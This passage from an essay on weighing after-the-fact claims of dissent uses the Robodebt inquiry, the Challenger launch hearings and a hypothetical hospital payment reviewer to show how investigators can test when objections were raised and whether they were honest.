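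Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, emailed concerns about income "smoothing" in January 2015. According to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion* (2023), she told the inquiry that she learned only in January 2017 that the scheme used averaging. The early email does not disprove this, because she could have thought that the department running the scheme had dropped the idea. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that in February and March 2017 she intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Her early doubts do not excuse that, even if she told the truth about when she learned of the averaging.

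After the inquiry reported, Stuart Robert, the minister responsible when the scheme ended, said he had "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post. This account clearly benefited him, but investigators could check it against dates and other witnesses. Renée Leon, who had run his department, testified that he at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. The Royal Commission rejected his account of how promptly he had acted and found that Leon had taken the first steps. Bill Shorten, a political opponent and a minister in the next government, quotes the inquiry's wording of that finding in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

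### How organisations use dissent after the event

An organisation can also benefit from a past objection. If it tells an auditor that staff raised concerns and managers dealt with them, the decision looks more careful than if nobody had objected.

Robodebt shows how this can happen in stages. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and officials at the Department of Social Services objected to it early on. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, then rewrote the proposal to look as if it no longer involved averaging, although he knew it did. Anyone comparing the drafts would have thought the objection had worked. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found he had deliberately misled two officials at Social Services, one of them Kimber.

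The Ombudsman began asking questions two years later. Wilson left a 2014 legal advice out of Social Services' first response. The second response stated that Human Services had changed how it used averaging after the 2015 objections, that Social Services therefore no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she knew all three statements were misleading. The response had made the real objections of 2015 part of a false argument that the scheme was lawful. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. It continued until 2019, though nobody can know whether a truthful answer would have ended it sooner.

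Something similar happened at NASA within hours. At five in the morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of their centre, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the weather and that everyone had resolved it. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. Nobody can check whether he would have. He also admitted knowing that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F. He had not passed this on because he understood that the matter was settled.

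Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about genuine challenges that are recorded only after the decision. Such a record shows that the organisation heard the dissent, but not that the dissent could have changed anything. Suppose Mara's manager adds a note to the file the day after the fraud: "Reviewer raised concerns. Team discussed and agreed to proceed." The note makes the manager look attentive and suggests that Mara changed her mind. If she had only muttered that the account looked odd, both impressions would be false.

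An investigator can test an organisation's claim that it settled an objection by asking the objector whether she thought it was settled, and then checking what changed in practice. In the Robodebt case, a sample of debt calculations would have shown that the averaging had continued. Notes written late are still worth keeping, because people sometimes can't write things down until an emergency is over. Each note should give its author and the date it was written, and the person whose views it describes should be able to add a correction.

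### When late dissent deserves a fair hearing

One good reason for voicing dissent late is having had nowhere to voice it earlier. If a reviewer's screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the absence of a written objection is little evidence of what she thought, and the organisation should not hold it against her. But she could still have telephoned somebody, and an investigator should ask why she did not.

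People may also have stayed silent because they feared reprisals, which is why some NRC staff avoided the agency's dissent procedures. To judge whether a reviewer's fear was reasonable, an investigator can look at what happened to colleagues who objected. If her manager moved the last two objectors to worse jobs, her silence is easy to understand, her later claim is more believable, and she may deserve less blame. But this does not show that she disagreed, since people who agreed with the manager would also have been silent.

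A person who learns only later why an action was wrong should say that she objects now, not that she objected then. Lund's testimony at the Challenger hearings is a good example. He had presented the recommendation against launching, then reversed it after a colleague told him to put on his "management hat". He testified that he had realised only days later what had gone wrong. His company normally had to show NASA that the rocket was ready to fly. That evening its engineers had tried to prove that it would fail, and when the engineers could not, the managers approved the launch. Lund admitted that he should have noticed.

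Lund's testimony hardly excuses him, because he had the engineers' evidence and changed his position anyway. But it is among the most useful statements in the hearings, because it describes a mistake that other organisations can avoid. A hospital makes the same mistake if it expects reviewers to prove fraud before holding up a payment, instead of requiring the person who wants the payment to show that the account is genuine.

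To learn from a later claim of dissent, investigators mainly need to know whether the facts in it are true. Before accepting it as an excuse when deciding whom to punish, they also need to know what the person thought at the time, whom she told and whether she could have refused.

The purposes can conflict, because people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. In Australia, prosecutors cannot use a witness's evidence to the National Anti-Corruption Commission against that witness in criminal proceedings. Wilson admitted to the Commission that she had probably left out the 2014 advice, and Withnell admitted that he had always known about the averaging. The Commission used these admissions to find serious corrupt conduct on the balance of probabilities. Without them, it saw too little evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so it did not refer either official to prosecutors.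 The public got a fuller explanation and the officials avoided a possible trial, but nobody knows whether they would have said as much without the protection.

A hospital could make a similar promise for interviews about what went wrong, and base any disciplinary case on evidence from before the payment. The promise should not cover lies told during the inquiry.

### Mara's statement

In the original example, Mara did not say she had been against the payment until after the fraud. Readers know she had doubts because the story includes them, but an investigator would know only that the log records her approval and that she has a reason to distance herself from it. On the invented figures above, her claim raises the chance that she really objected from 20% to 27%. The lack of a recorded objection should not lower that chance, because the hospital gave her nowhere to write one.

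Suppose the investigator then finds a message that Mara sent to a colleague two minutes before she clicked: "New account for this supplier, came by email. Don't like it." If 30% of objectors and 1% of other approvers would have sent a message like this, the chance that she objected rises to about 92%.

The message would do much less to excuse her, because she sent it to somebody who could not stop the payment. Her claim that she objected is a little more believable because it amounts to admitting that she saw the danger, which partly damages her. Her manager's pressure is a better defence, and she can raise it without claiming that she objected.

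Her statement would still be useful to the hospital. She says that her manager was pressing for payment that day and that one button approved both the new account and the transfer. The hospital can check both claims in the manager's messages and the saved screen, without deciding whether to believe her about her doubts. It can also ask the other reviewers whether they have approved payments that worried them. If several have, the hospital should change how it handles urgent payments, whatever it decides about Mara.
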